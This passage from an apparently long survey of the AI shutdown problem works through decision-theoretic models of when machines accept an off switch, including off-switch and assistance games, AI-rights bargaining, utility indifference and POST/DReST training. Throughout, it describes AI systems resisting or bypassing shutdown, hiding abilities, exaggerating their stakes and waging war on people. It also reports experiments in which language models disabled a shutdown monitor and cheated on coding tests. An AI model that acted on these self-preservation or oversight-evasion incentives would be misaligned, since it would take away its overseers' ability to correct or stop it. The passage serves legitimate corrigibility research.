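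Uncertainty about payoffs makes a difference here, even though planning machines can normally replace an uncertain reward with its average, a shortcut researchers have long used. A travel machine that could only book or switch itself off would compare 2.8 with 0 and book, just as it would if it were certain that U was 2.8. The shortcut also applies in the office-supplies game once the human has finished her turn. If the robot can infer from her two staples only that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, it does best to act as if θ were 1/6.

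But the shortcut works only when the machine can't learn more about its reward before it acts. When it can wait for her decision, a machine that is certain that U is 2.8 expects 2.8 whether it waits or not, so it gains nothing by deferring. A machine that is unsure whether U is +10 or −8 may assign the trip the same average value of 2.8, but it expects 6 from waiting and so has a positive incentive to defer. Russell considers this flow of information about preferences, from people to machines while the machines are running, the main difference between his proposal and the standard model.

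### A machine that is certain

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper covers a machine that is certain of the exact value of U. If the machine believes U is positive, deferring cannot help, because at best the human allows an action the machine would have taken anyway. Its incentive to defer is −U(1 − π(U)). If it believes U is negative, the incentive is Uπ(U), because the human might allow an action the machine would have dropped. Both expressions are negative unless the human is sure to choose correctly, in which case they are 0. A machine that is certain of U will therefore defer only to a perfectly rational human, and it gains nothing by doing so.

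For example, suppose the travel machine is certain that the trip is worth +10 to the woman, and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will stop it by mistake. Δ is then −0.5, and the machine books at once. It makes the same calculation if it is wrong and the trip is really worth −8, since from its point of view any objection from her would be a mistake. This is a serious problem, as people need the switch most when a machine is confidently wrong. (If the machine is uncertain and she sometimes errs, its incentive depends on how its uncertainty compares with her error rate, which the same paper treats in a second theorem.)

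Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. A travel machine that learned nothing from a customer's past bookings would let her decide, but it would have little basis for choosing which of hundreds of possible trips to propose. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors calculated the effect for a machine that receives a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The machine was most valuable to customers when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain increased its incentive to defer but reduced its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

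### Assistance compared with reward learning

In a common way of training AI systems from human feedback, developers first use people's comparisons or ratings of a system's outputs to build a model of the reward, then train the system to maximise the reward that this model predicts. In a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues argue that a machine does better if it learns what people want and acts on it as part of the same plan.

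Their example is a robot that has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the human wants, while she is too busy to answer. A robot playing an assistance game can make the crust first, since every pie needs one, and ask about the filling later. It can plan to do this because it expects to learn more. A robot that finished learning before it started to act would have to choose a filling based on what it already knew.

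The travel machine shows how this affects interruption. Suppose past ratings leave a two-stage system with the odds of 0.6 and 0.4. If it treats the trip's value as settled at the average of 2.8, it has no reason to ask before booking. Developers could add a rule that it must ask, but an assistant with the same odds needs no such rule because it does better by asking. The main drawback is that assistance problems are harder to solve, because the machine has to consider what it might learn later as well as what to do now.

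Shared payoffs should also make a machine less inclined to mislead people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message and the other acts on it. In most signalling games the players may want different things, so the sender can have a reason to bluff. In an assistance game the receiver tries to maximise the sender's payoff, so the human sender has no reason to misrepresent what she wants. The machine likewise gains nothing by hiding a bad connection from a rational traveller, because her wrong decision would lower its payoff too. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which applies assistance games on a larger scale, also cites removing incentives for deception as an advantage over training from human feedback. The argument is weaker when the traveller makes mistakes,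 because a machine that expects her to choose badly may do better by steering her.

### Whether the model assumes the hardest part

Some AI safety researchers object that Theorem 1 assumes a machine that already wants what is good for the human. If engineers could build such a machine, they would have solved most of the problem, and whether it accepted being switched off would be a minor question. On this view, the theorem is correct but does little to help anyone build a safe machine.

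Proponents reply that a machine has no interests until someone gives it an objective. An employee brings their own desires to a job, and an employer has to design wages and rules around them. For an artificial agent, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, misalignment comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty about the human's reward, because designers who could describe the correct reward could program it in. Designers can also direct a machine towards the human's preferences without knowing them. They could build the travel machine to maximise U without writing down the value of any trip.

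This reply makes the assumption less demanding, because designers no longer need a complete list of what she wants. But they still need a correct account of how her behaviour relates to what she wants, and they can get that wrong too. Suppose they assume that people always enjoy trips to places they have searched for. The machine then assigns zero probability to U being negative, so E[max(−U, 0)] is 0 and it gains nothing by deferring. If it also assigns some probability to her pressing the switch by mistake, it will bypass her. Hadfield-Menell found a similar problem in a game about following orders. A robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes however many orders it observes.

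Russell says researchers would still have to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and other branches of AI so that they don't assume a known objective. Machines would also have to learn from people whose actions reflect their preferences badly. For example, a machine that assumed every chess move was rational would conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

The objection is harder to answer for systems whose objectives nobody writes down. Developers train today's language models on examples and feedback, and they can't set a model's payoff equal to U. The claim that misalignment is only a matter of missing information assumes that designers can give a machine whatever objective they choose. If they can't, Theorem 1 describes an incentive they might try to produce through training, but it doesn't show that training has produced it. A travel machine trained both to please its customers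 and to complete bookings might end up with payoffs that only partly matched the woman's, and the theorem would not apply to it.

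## Partly conflicting payoffs: bargains between humans and machines

Most machines will probably have payoffs that only partly overlap with people's. A travel-booking machine, for example, may do better when a trip suits the woman using it, but also gain something from a booking she regrets. Whether it lets her stop a booking depends on how much it would lose and whether she can credibly offer it something in return.

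### The trip with a private stake

Suppose the machine receives U, as it does with shared payoffs, plus a private stake k whenever the booking goes through. The stake is worth nothing to the woman. This example builds on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game but is not a result from their paper. The machine's payoffs are as follows.

| Machine's choice | Trip suits her (probability 0.6) | Trip does not suit her (probability 0.4) | Average |
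|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass: book at once | 10 + k | −8 + k | 2.8 + k |
| Defer: propose and wait | 10 + k | 0 | 6 + 0.6k |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bypassing her is the best alternative to waiting, so the incentive to defer is

Δ = (6 + 0.6k) − (2.8 + k) = 3.2 − 0.4k.

The machine defers only while its stake k is at most 8, the average harm the switch prevents when she uses it. The same rule holds for other numbers, so a machine can accept interruption even if its payoffs don't exactly match hers. But if a bad trip did her only 1 unit of harm, any stake above 1 would make the machine bypass her. A slightly selfish machine would therefore override people first on matters where they have little to lose.

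She could also pay the machine a cancellation fee c whenever she presses the switch. Assume that the machine cares how the trip turns out for her but not what the fee costs her. Waiting is then worth 0.4c more to the machine, and the limit on k rises from 8 to 8 + c. A machine with a stake of 12 would wait if the fee were at least 4.

Paying the machine a fee can leave her better off. Without a fee, this machine books at once and she gets 2.8 on average. With a fee of 4, her average rises to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4. She would pay up to 8, her loss from a bad trip, so she and the machine can agree on a fee as long as k is no more than 16.

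A fee can also be too high. If c is greater than 10 + k, the machine earns more when she stops a trip than when she takes one she enjoys, so it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by making good trips sound bad. Some researchers have proposed building machines that seek shutdown, but a travel machine that did so would be no use to her. She would never pay that much from her own pocket, but a designer who gives the machine reward points instead of money might set the fee that high by accident, because the points cost nothing.

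Two further problems arise even when a suitable fee exists. First, the machine can exaggerate its stake. A machine with a stake of 6 would wait without payment, but it can gain 4 per cancelled trip by claiming that its stake is 12. Second, once the machine has waited and she has pressed the switch, she is better off not paying. A machine that expects this will ignore her offer and book at once.

### Attack or ignore

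Making promises believable is a central difficulty in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, consider AI systems with roughly human abilities that can anticipate what people will do and whose goals differ from their owners'. Under current law, an owner may delete or retrain such a system at will, and has a reason to, since a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%.

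In this model, people and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. An AI attack is anything that keeps people from pursuing theirs. Each pair of payoffs lists the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
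| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI ignores people, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. People do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, although both sides would do better if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Saklakov's machine also fought when it expected to gain, but here people gain by attacking as well.

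In setting the payoffs, Salib and Goldstein assume that a one-sided attacker captures resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that it is better to attack than to be caught defending. They acknowledge that other reasonable payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A more serious limitation is that the model has no move for a small interruption. An operator who briefly stops a machine to repair it is hardly attacking it. Salib and Goldstein reason that any attack that falls short of permanent victory invites a counterattack, so both sides will try to win permanently. That is plausible for a struggle over control, but much less so for routine repairs.

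### Why a right not to be shut down may not be enough

One apparent solution is to give AI systems a legal right not to be deleted or needlessly shut down, while still letting people make them work on human goals. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, the AI chooses whether to attack or obey, and people choose whether to exploit or ignore it. When the AI obeys and people exploit it, protection from the worst treatment raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500.

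Obedience is now stable because an exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, while people get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by ignoring it. The right works much like the woman's cancellation fee. People give up part of their gain so that the AI has less reason to resist.

As with the fee, there may be no transfer that suits both sides. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided human attack was originally worth more than 4,000. At 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can solve it.

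The arrangement is also strange because it is stable only while people exploit the AI. If they left it alone instead, it would get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by obeying.

Salib and Goldstein mainly object that people would have a continuing reason to break their word. Each added protection for the AI requires them to give something up, and the more generous the protection, the more they would gain by withdrawing it. An AI that expects them to withdraw it faces the same incentives as in the original game.

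### Why trade might do better

A contract in which each side simply promises not to attack the other would not help either. If an AI broke it by overthrowing human institutions, no court would be left to hear the case, and if people broke it by destroying the AI, the AI could not sue.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose that the law let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Courts can enforce a contract of that size. Without enforcement, each side would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing back. Enforcement makes keeping the agreement the better choice for both, and each then gets a payoff of 3 per trade in the model.

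A trade yields a payoff of only 3, compared with 5,000 for an attack, but an attack ends the relationship, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. People don't have to be generous for this to work, because they benefit from the trades too.

The figure of 1,667 is less informative than it looks because the model sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 whenever it attacks, even if it has already earned thousands from trade. A real attacker would usually keep those earnings. Expected future trade deters it, so a long history of trade gives little protection if both sides think trade is about to end. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round.

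Patience matters more than they suggest in a footnote, where they write that discounting future payoffs would generally just increase the number of trades required. With a discount factor γ, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is above 5,000 only if each side discounts by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. With γ = 0.99, the whole series is worth 300, so no number of trades would reach 5,000. The limit is not very demanding for parties that trade every day, since it is equivalent to discounting by about 20% a year, but it is extremely demanding for parties that trade once a year.

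Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack as well. The higher the value of future trade to each side, V, the more risk of attack a side can accept and still cooperate. A side should cooperate only if it puts the chance of being attacked below about 0.1% when V is 5,001, or below about 83% when V is 10,000. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than an attack before either side should cooperate despite serious suspicion.

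Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general mechanism, but they come from people with similar needs and abilities, none of whom could be switched off or copied.

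### When each side depends on the other

People and AI systems may rely on each other even before anyone gives AI systems rights. An AI may need people to run its power stations and replace broken hardware, while people may need the AI to run their supply chains. If so, an attack by either side would destroy something useful to the attacker.

Suppose this reduces the value of a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,000 for both sides. If one side ignores the other, the other now does better to ignore it too, since that is worth 3,000 and attacking is worth only 2,000. Peace becomes an equilibrium even in a single round, though mutual attack is one too.

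In this model, peace requires each side to depend on the other. If only people's payoff from attacking falls to 2,000, the AI still gains by attacking. People can predict that, so they attack too. If only the AI's payoff from attacking falls, perhaps because people have built a better off switch, people still gain by attacking. An AI that expects this does better to fight and get 1,000 than to give in and get nothing. An off switch that makes rebellion less rewarding therefore brings peace only if people also have a reason not to use it whenever they would profit.

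The bargain also depends on which people the AI is dealing with. A company may hesitate to shut down its best system because a competitor would overtake it. A new system that can run only on that company's computers has good reason to keep the company in business. Once the system can run elsewhere, that reason weakens, and a bargain that was stable at first may become unstable.

Humans and AIs could also have options besides attacking or ignoring each other. People might give an AI more computing time in stages, as long as it accepts inspections and keeps to agreed limits. The AI might make itself so useful that people can't do without it. This could prevent a war, but it could also make people afraid to shut the AI down.

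### Why bargains fail

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. War destroys things both sides value, so they should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions and asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that scholars have since come to see war as a failure of bargaining.

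Suppose two sides are competing for a fixed stock of resources. A war would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 40%. They can bargain over the 20% that war would destroy.

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational parties might still fight. First, each has private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides in this example believed they had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56% from war, and no division could give them both that much. Second, they may be unable to commit to a settlement they both prefer to war.

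Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and argues that both problems would be unusually severe. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and a war with them would involve untried weapons. AI systems and people might also interpret the same evidence differently.

Private information can affect ordinary interruptions too. An AI might hide an ability because it expects people to shut it down if they discover it, or it might exaggerate its ability to resist to get better terms, like the travel machine that overstates its stake.

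The commitment problem is hardest when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose people would win a war today with probability 0.8, but expect that probability to fall to 0.2 as AI systems improve. War destroys 20% of the resources, so fighting now gives people 64% on average. If they wait, a stronger AI could demand at least 64%, leaving them at most 36%. The AI could promise not to use its future strength, but people would have little reason to believe it. In this simplified case, people do better by attacking now if they expect their chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

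Goldstein adds that the two sides may find it hard to agree on limits once a conflict begins. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities, civilians or prisoners. An AI may have none of these, so it isn't obvious what each side would offer to spare. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more like people, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. The first two proposals follow directly from the theory. Political participation is more speculative, since it gives the AI influence over the rules meant to restrain it.

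### Paying a machine that has been switched off

Shutdown makes it especially hard for people to commit to a deal. A supplier who isn't paid can sue or refuse to do business again, but a machine that has been switched off can do neither. Paying the machine beforehand only reverses the problem, because it could take the payment and then bypass the person anyway.

A third party could hold the payment and release it once the machine has stopped. But the machine would need to value something that happens while it is off. A travel-booking machine that counts only the commissions it earns while running would gain nothing from money released after it stops. One whose goal was to help people visit Lisbon could gain if the money paid for someone's flight there.

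Developers could also promise to store a retired AI model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that someone could run it again. That would make a shutdown reversible and might weaken the model's reason to resist it.

For example, Omohundro's chess robot can expect to win 100 games if it keeps running, but it has a 30% chance of being switched off and winning none, so leaving the switch alone is worth 70 games. If disabling the switch would take the time needed to win 20 games, the robot would still disable it, because that leaves 80. Now suppose that a robot that has been switched off has a 50% chance of being restarted later and winning its 100 games. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 70 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 85 games, so the robot would do better to accept the risk of shutdown.

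A promise to store a model is relatively easy to believe because storage costs the developer little. Running the model again costs more, and the chess robot gains nothing unless someone does. Storage is also poor compensation for a machine that wants to affect events this week, or one that objects to a replacement with different goals. A promise can affect a machine's choice only if the machine knows about it and believes it.

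### Who would enforce the agreement

The most immediate objection to these bargains is that people control the courts, so they could let an AI sign contracts and then refuse to enforce them. They could also tax away everything it earned. Some scholars of international relations similarly argue that powerful states obey the law only when it suits them.

Salib and Goldstein reply that companies, judges and police officers do not decide each day whether to obey the law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contracts if the law treats the AI as property, but most people will probably go along with those contracts if the law recognises them. Granting AIs rights early could also show that people intend to cooperate, because they would be giving up work they could have taken for free.

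This answer is reasonable for a vaccine contract or a cancellation fee. It could also cover a switched-off machine, if the law let a trustee claim on its behalf, as an executor does for a dead person. It is less convincing for an agreement whose breach would destroy the courts. For that case, Salib and Goldstein rely on the value of future trade instead.

### Whether growing power would undo it

Trade stops protecting people if AI systems no longer need anything from them. Salib and Goldstein respond that comparative advantage could still give AI systems a reason to trade. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of paid work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers, freeing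 its computing power for something it values more.

The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that lacks chips can gain by employing people. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy might prefer to do the work itself and take the energy people were using. Salib and Goldstein accept that, in that case, trade would not keep people safe.

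They also accept that rights could make matters worse. An AI that can't yet defeat people might use its earnings to become powerful enough to win easily, and then attack. They would therefore forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or buying weapons and political influence. Such rules would help only if people could detect violations in time.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This depends on their prediction that, without rights, an AI of this kind would almost certainly attack. If many such systems would have accepted human control anyway, giving them resources would only add risk.

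### Whether rights would weaken the off switch

Another objection is that rights for AI systems would make interruption harder just when people need it. An operator might hesitate to interrupt an AI that could sue for deliberate damage, and an AI with money could hire lawyers or buy computing time elsewhere.

Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by withholding some rights from AI systems, including the rights to copy themselves freely and to keep their activities private. People would also keep developing ways to shut them down. These methods would not have to work every time, because even an unreliable one makes an attack riskier for the AI.

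They also expect people to override AI rights if an AI attempted a takeover. That makes the proposal safer for people but weakens the promise it depends on. An AI might worry that people would withdraw its rights after another AI's attack or a false alarm. A rule that limited the response to the system responsible would be more reassuring, provided people could identify that system and would follow the rule when frightened.

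Rights and payments could also be a bad deal when a machine would have accepted interruption without them. A travel machine with a stake of 12 waits for the woman's decision only if she pays it. A machine with a stake of 6 would wait anyway, so paying it a fee of 4 would cost her an average of 1.6 per trip for no benefit.

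## Acceptance built into the machine's preferences

A bargain over the off switch works only if people roughly know the machine's preferences and the machine believes they will keep their side of it. Designers could avoid bargaining by shaping the machine's preferences so that it gains nothing by influencing the switch, regardless of its other payoffs or its beliefs about the person who controls the switch.

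### Compensating the machine for shutdown

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out this aim in their 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Nayebi (2025) restates their requirements in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The machine should shut down when the button is pressed, and it should not try to prevent or cause a press. Any machines it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the machine should pursue its ordinary goal as well as it can. Soares and his co-authors also wanted a machine that tends to repair its safety measures if they break.

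They examined utility indifference, a method Armstrong had proposed earlier. With no compensation, Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown, and with a credit of 120 games it seeks shutdown. Utility indifference sets the credit at exactly 100, the number of games the robot expects to win if it keeps running. The robot then expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the switch. Disabling the switch would take the time needed to win one game, leaving it with only 99. The 30% chance of a press therefore no longer affects what it does. The credit exists only in the robot's own scoring, so unlike a cancellation fee, people don't have to pay it and can't go back on it.

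The credit a machine receives for being stopped has to equal the reward it would have earned if nobody had stopped it. Suppose instead that whenever its user stops a trip, a travel-planning machine receives the average value of the trips she allows. If some trips are worth 10 to her and others 4, the machine gains by making the trips worth 4 sound terrible. She stops them, the average value of the trips she allows rises to 10, and the machine gets 10 for each stopped trip instead of 4.

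Even with the right credit, the robot is at best indifferent to the switch. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would take as long as winning one game, the robot expects 99 if it fixes the wire and 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch broken. It also has no reason to spend time making its helper programs obey the switch. Soares and his co-authors pointed out such weaknesses themselves and concluded that the problem was still open.

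*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer that designers can add to a utility-maximising machine. The machine then has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman proves that the layer works as intended in a large set of non-hostile worlds, but notes that hostile worlds may contain forces strong enough to break it.

### What a learner picks up from being stopped

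A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid the places where people switch it off, even if it never plans to stop them from doing so. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted interruptions during training not to affect what the machine learns to do.

Suppose a robot can deliver parts through a workshop, for a reward of 10, or around the outside of the building, for a reward of 6. Staff in the workshop stop it half the time, and a stopped delivery earns nothing. What the robot learns from this depends on which of two standard learning methods it uses.

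Sarsa estimates the value of entering the workshop from what the robot actually does next, including the times when staff make it stop. Its estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to go round the outside, where nobody supervises it. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available next, even if staff forced the robot to do something else. Carrying on is the best action and is worth 10, so the robot keeps using the workshop. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Q-learning still needs enough uninterrupted deliveries to discover that carrying on is worth 10.

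The Q-learning robot accepts interruption because it learns as though nobody will ever stop it again, which is a fairly weak form of acceptance. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the approach works only if the machine's model of the world leaves out both the machine and the shutdown signals. Nayebi adds that the approach does not make a machine honest or ensure that its successors obey.

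### Scoring actions as if the machine had refused

Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts changes, including shutdown. Designers first give the machine a way to refuse a shutdown request without penalty. They then score every action by how well the machine predicts it would achieve its original goal if it refused, even when it actually accepts. Finally, they add a small bonus for accepting.

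With a bonus of 1, the chess robot's scores are as follows.

| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Play, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Play, accept shutdown | 70 | 101 |
| Disable the switch, refuse shutdown | 99 | 99 |
| Disable the switch, accept shutdown | 99 | 100 |

The robot now does best by playing chess and accepting shutdown. It receives its score as soon as it picks an action, and nothing later counts, so it has no future reward to protect. Hudson proves that the transformed robot performs as well as the original until someone requests a change. An extended version also penalises the robot for creating machines that would refuse such requests.

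In a simulated grid where an agent had to pass a tile that might trigger shutdown, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while ordinary training and simple rewards for accepting shutdown almost never did. Hudson also tried the transformation as a written instruction to three language models facing coding tests they could pass only by cheating. The share of runs in which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73% to 1%. They still cheated in about 92% of runs, because the transformation doesn't change the original goal. The language-model result is weaker evidence than the grid result, because a model that follows an instruction to accept shutdown may have no lasting preference for accepting it.

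The main worry is that a machine that accepts any update sent through the proper channel will also accept one that replaces the transformed goal with an ordinary goal, and it may then resist the next update. Hudson acknowledges that the people who control the channel could use it to serve private interests. The transformation also doesn't rule out ways of blocking the switch that leave the machine no worse off, so designers have to make sure that tampering always leaves it worse off.

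### When a machine will try to influence the button

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, asked which features of a machine's preferences lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. In three theorems published in 2024, he showed that machines that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try either to stop the button being pressed or to get it pressed.

One theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a machine that prefers what happens when nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause it. One of these assumptions is that the machine has no preference for or against tampering with the button for its own sake.

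Another shows that a useful machine will usually have such a preference. Suppose a machine discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, either early or late, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. If it were indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 3 with a late one, it would have to prefer 4 with an early shutdown to 3 with a late one. The machine can therefore be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome. In at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of an early and a late outcome, it has a preference, and so a reason to influence the button.

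The remaining theorem shows that a more patient machine will give up more to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the machine would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it runs for an extra day in which it finds nothing. It would give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. Patience had the same effect in Saklakov's model of a machine deciding whether to confront people.

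### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The theorems about usefulness and patience both assume that, for any two outcomes, the machine either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Someone with no preference between a week in Lisbon and a week in the mountains may still have none after the Lisbon hotel takes €10 off the price. If she had been exactly indifferent, the discount would have made her prefer Lisbon.

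In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training machines to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. A POST machine prefers 5 facts to 4 when both runs are the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such a machine maximises its expected payoff while ignoring how likely each length is.

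The chess robot would then compare its options separately for each length of run. If it disables the switch, it wins 99 games instead of 100 in a long run and gains nothing in a short one. It therefore leaves the switch alone, whether the chance of a press is 30% or 90%. But it still wouldn't repair a loose wire if doing so took the time it needed to win a game.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward called DReST for training this into agents. An agent plays a series of short games in which it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a game length. If each repeat halved the reward, for example, two long games would earn 1 + 0.5, while one long and one short game would earn 1 + 1. The agent therefore does best by choosing between lengths at random and collecting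 as many coins as it can at whichever length it gets.

The team measures neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The team measures usefulness by the coins an agent collects as a share of the maximum possible at the same length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method from simple agents to neural networks and language models. On games they had not seen in training, the DReST agents were 11% more useful than ordinary ones with one training algorithm and 17% more useful with another. The language-model results warrant more caution. The researchers first reported that training cut the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. In a correction on 7 October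 2026, they explained that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the earlier results. They reran the experiments with larger models and shuffled options, and again found that the trained models were neutral and useful in new contexts.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that training of this kind imposes a high "safety tax" (a loss of performance). Usefulness would normally be measured by the total number of coins collected. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 4, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 4. A neutral agent that never misses a coin averages only 2.5, yet it receives a perfect usefulness score. Thornley maintains that neutral machines can still be useful. The loss in this example arises because the agent chooses the game's length itself, and it would be smaller where people decide when the machine stops.

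Hudson raises a further problem. A robot that ignores how likely each length is gives weight to very unlikely ones. After a shutdown order that leaves it a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run, it may spend its last minutes preparing for later games.

It is also unclear whether a machine would keep preferences with gaps in them. A machine that has no preference between 5 facts late and 3 early, or between 3 early and 4 late, could swap the first option for the second and the second for the third, ending up with 4 late facts when it could have had 5. Omohundro expects self-improving machines to remove flaws that cause them losses. But the machine could avoid this loss without filling the gap, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Training might not produce that habit, and further training might not preserve it.

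### Putting the switch above the task

Designers could instead let the machine rank every outcome but place obedience above the task. The machine in Nayebi's model has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its job. Their numerical weights are far enough apart that doing the job better can never make up for failing to wait.

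In the trip example, suppose designers give a travel machine 23 points for waiting and take away 23 if it books at once or switches itself off. None of the machines below can gain or lose more than 22 points on a trip. The example includes only two objectives, waiting and doing the job.

| Machine | Δ without the points | Δ with the points |
|---|---|---|
| Has opposed payoffs and knows only the odds | −6 | 40 |
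| Shares her payoffs, plus a private stake of 12 | −1.6 | 44.4 |
| Is certain the trip is worth +10 to her, and expects her to stop it by mistake 5% of the time | −0.5 | 45.5 |

The incentive to defer rises by 46 in every row, so all three machines wait. The opposed machine still has an incentive to lie to her about the trip, so Nayebi also ranks truthfulness above the task.

Nayebi first proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where shutdown always earns 0, disasters earn something positive, and the machine can rewire itself to receive a huge reward forever. This is less surprising than it sounds, because shutdown earns 0 even when someone has requested it. The main theorem shows that in a single round of an off-switch game where the machine can also send messages, a machine with the five objectives always waits, keeps the switch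 working and tells the truth, even if the human makes mistakes and regardless of what each player knows.

A machine that waits for approval can still do harm, since the human may approve something bad. To show that people don't lose on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human stops the machine whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

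Nayebi also extends the guarantee to machines that learn the five objectives imperfectly and act over many rounds. As stated, the conditions for this extension can all hold only if the machine values a reward one round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Even then, the bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds multiplies the learning error by more than 400 million, so the single-round result is much more informative.

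The approach also makes a machine less useful in ordinary use, because a machine that ranks waiting above everything else will ask permission even for trivial actions. It doesn't protect a machine whose objectives someone has overwritten. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every altered machine, whether it will ever disobey, although people can check a machine's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

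### Combining priority with uncertainty

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon try to combine a strict priority of this kind with the assistance game. In their version, the shared payoffs include a preference about the switch that depends on the human's instruction. If she says "shut down", she prefers the machine off, and if she says "stay on", she prefers it on.

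A fixed number of points for obeying isn't enough. A travel machine that lost 46 points by evading one press, but gained 10 on each of the five bookings it could then make, would come out 4 ahead. Making the points infinite doesn't help either, because every obedient outcome would then be infinitely good and the machine couldn't tell a good trip from a bad one. Benavoli and his co-authors have it compare obedience first and consider the trips only if obedience is equal. ("Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to values that no number of smaller ones can add up to.)

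They also allow the human's preferences to have gaps. Developers often train AI systems on data in which people had to choose one of two answers, even if they couldn't compare them. In that case, a perfectly rational person might choose differently on different days, which a machine would treat as error. A machine that is certain of its payoffs doesn't defer to someone who makes errors. If people can answer that they can't compare the options, a rational person no longer looks unreliable, and the machine never does worse by deferring to her.

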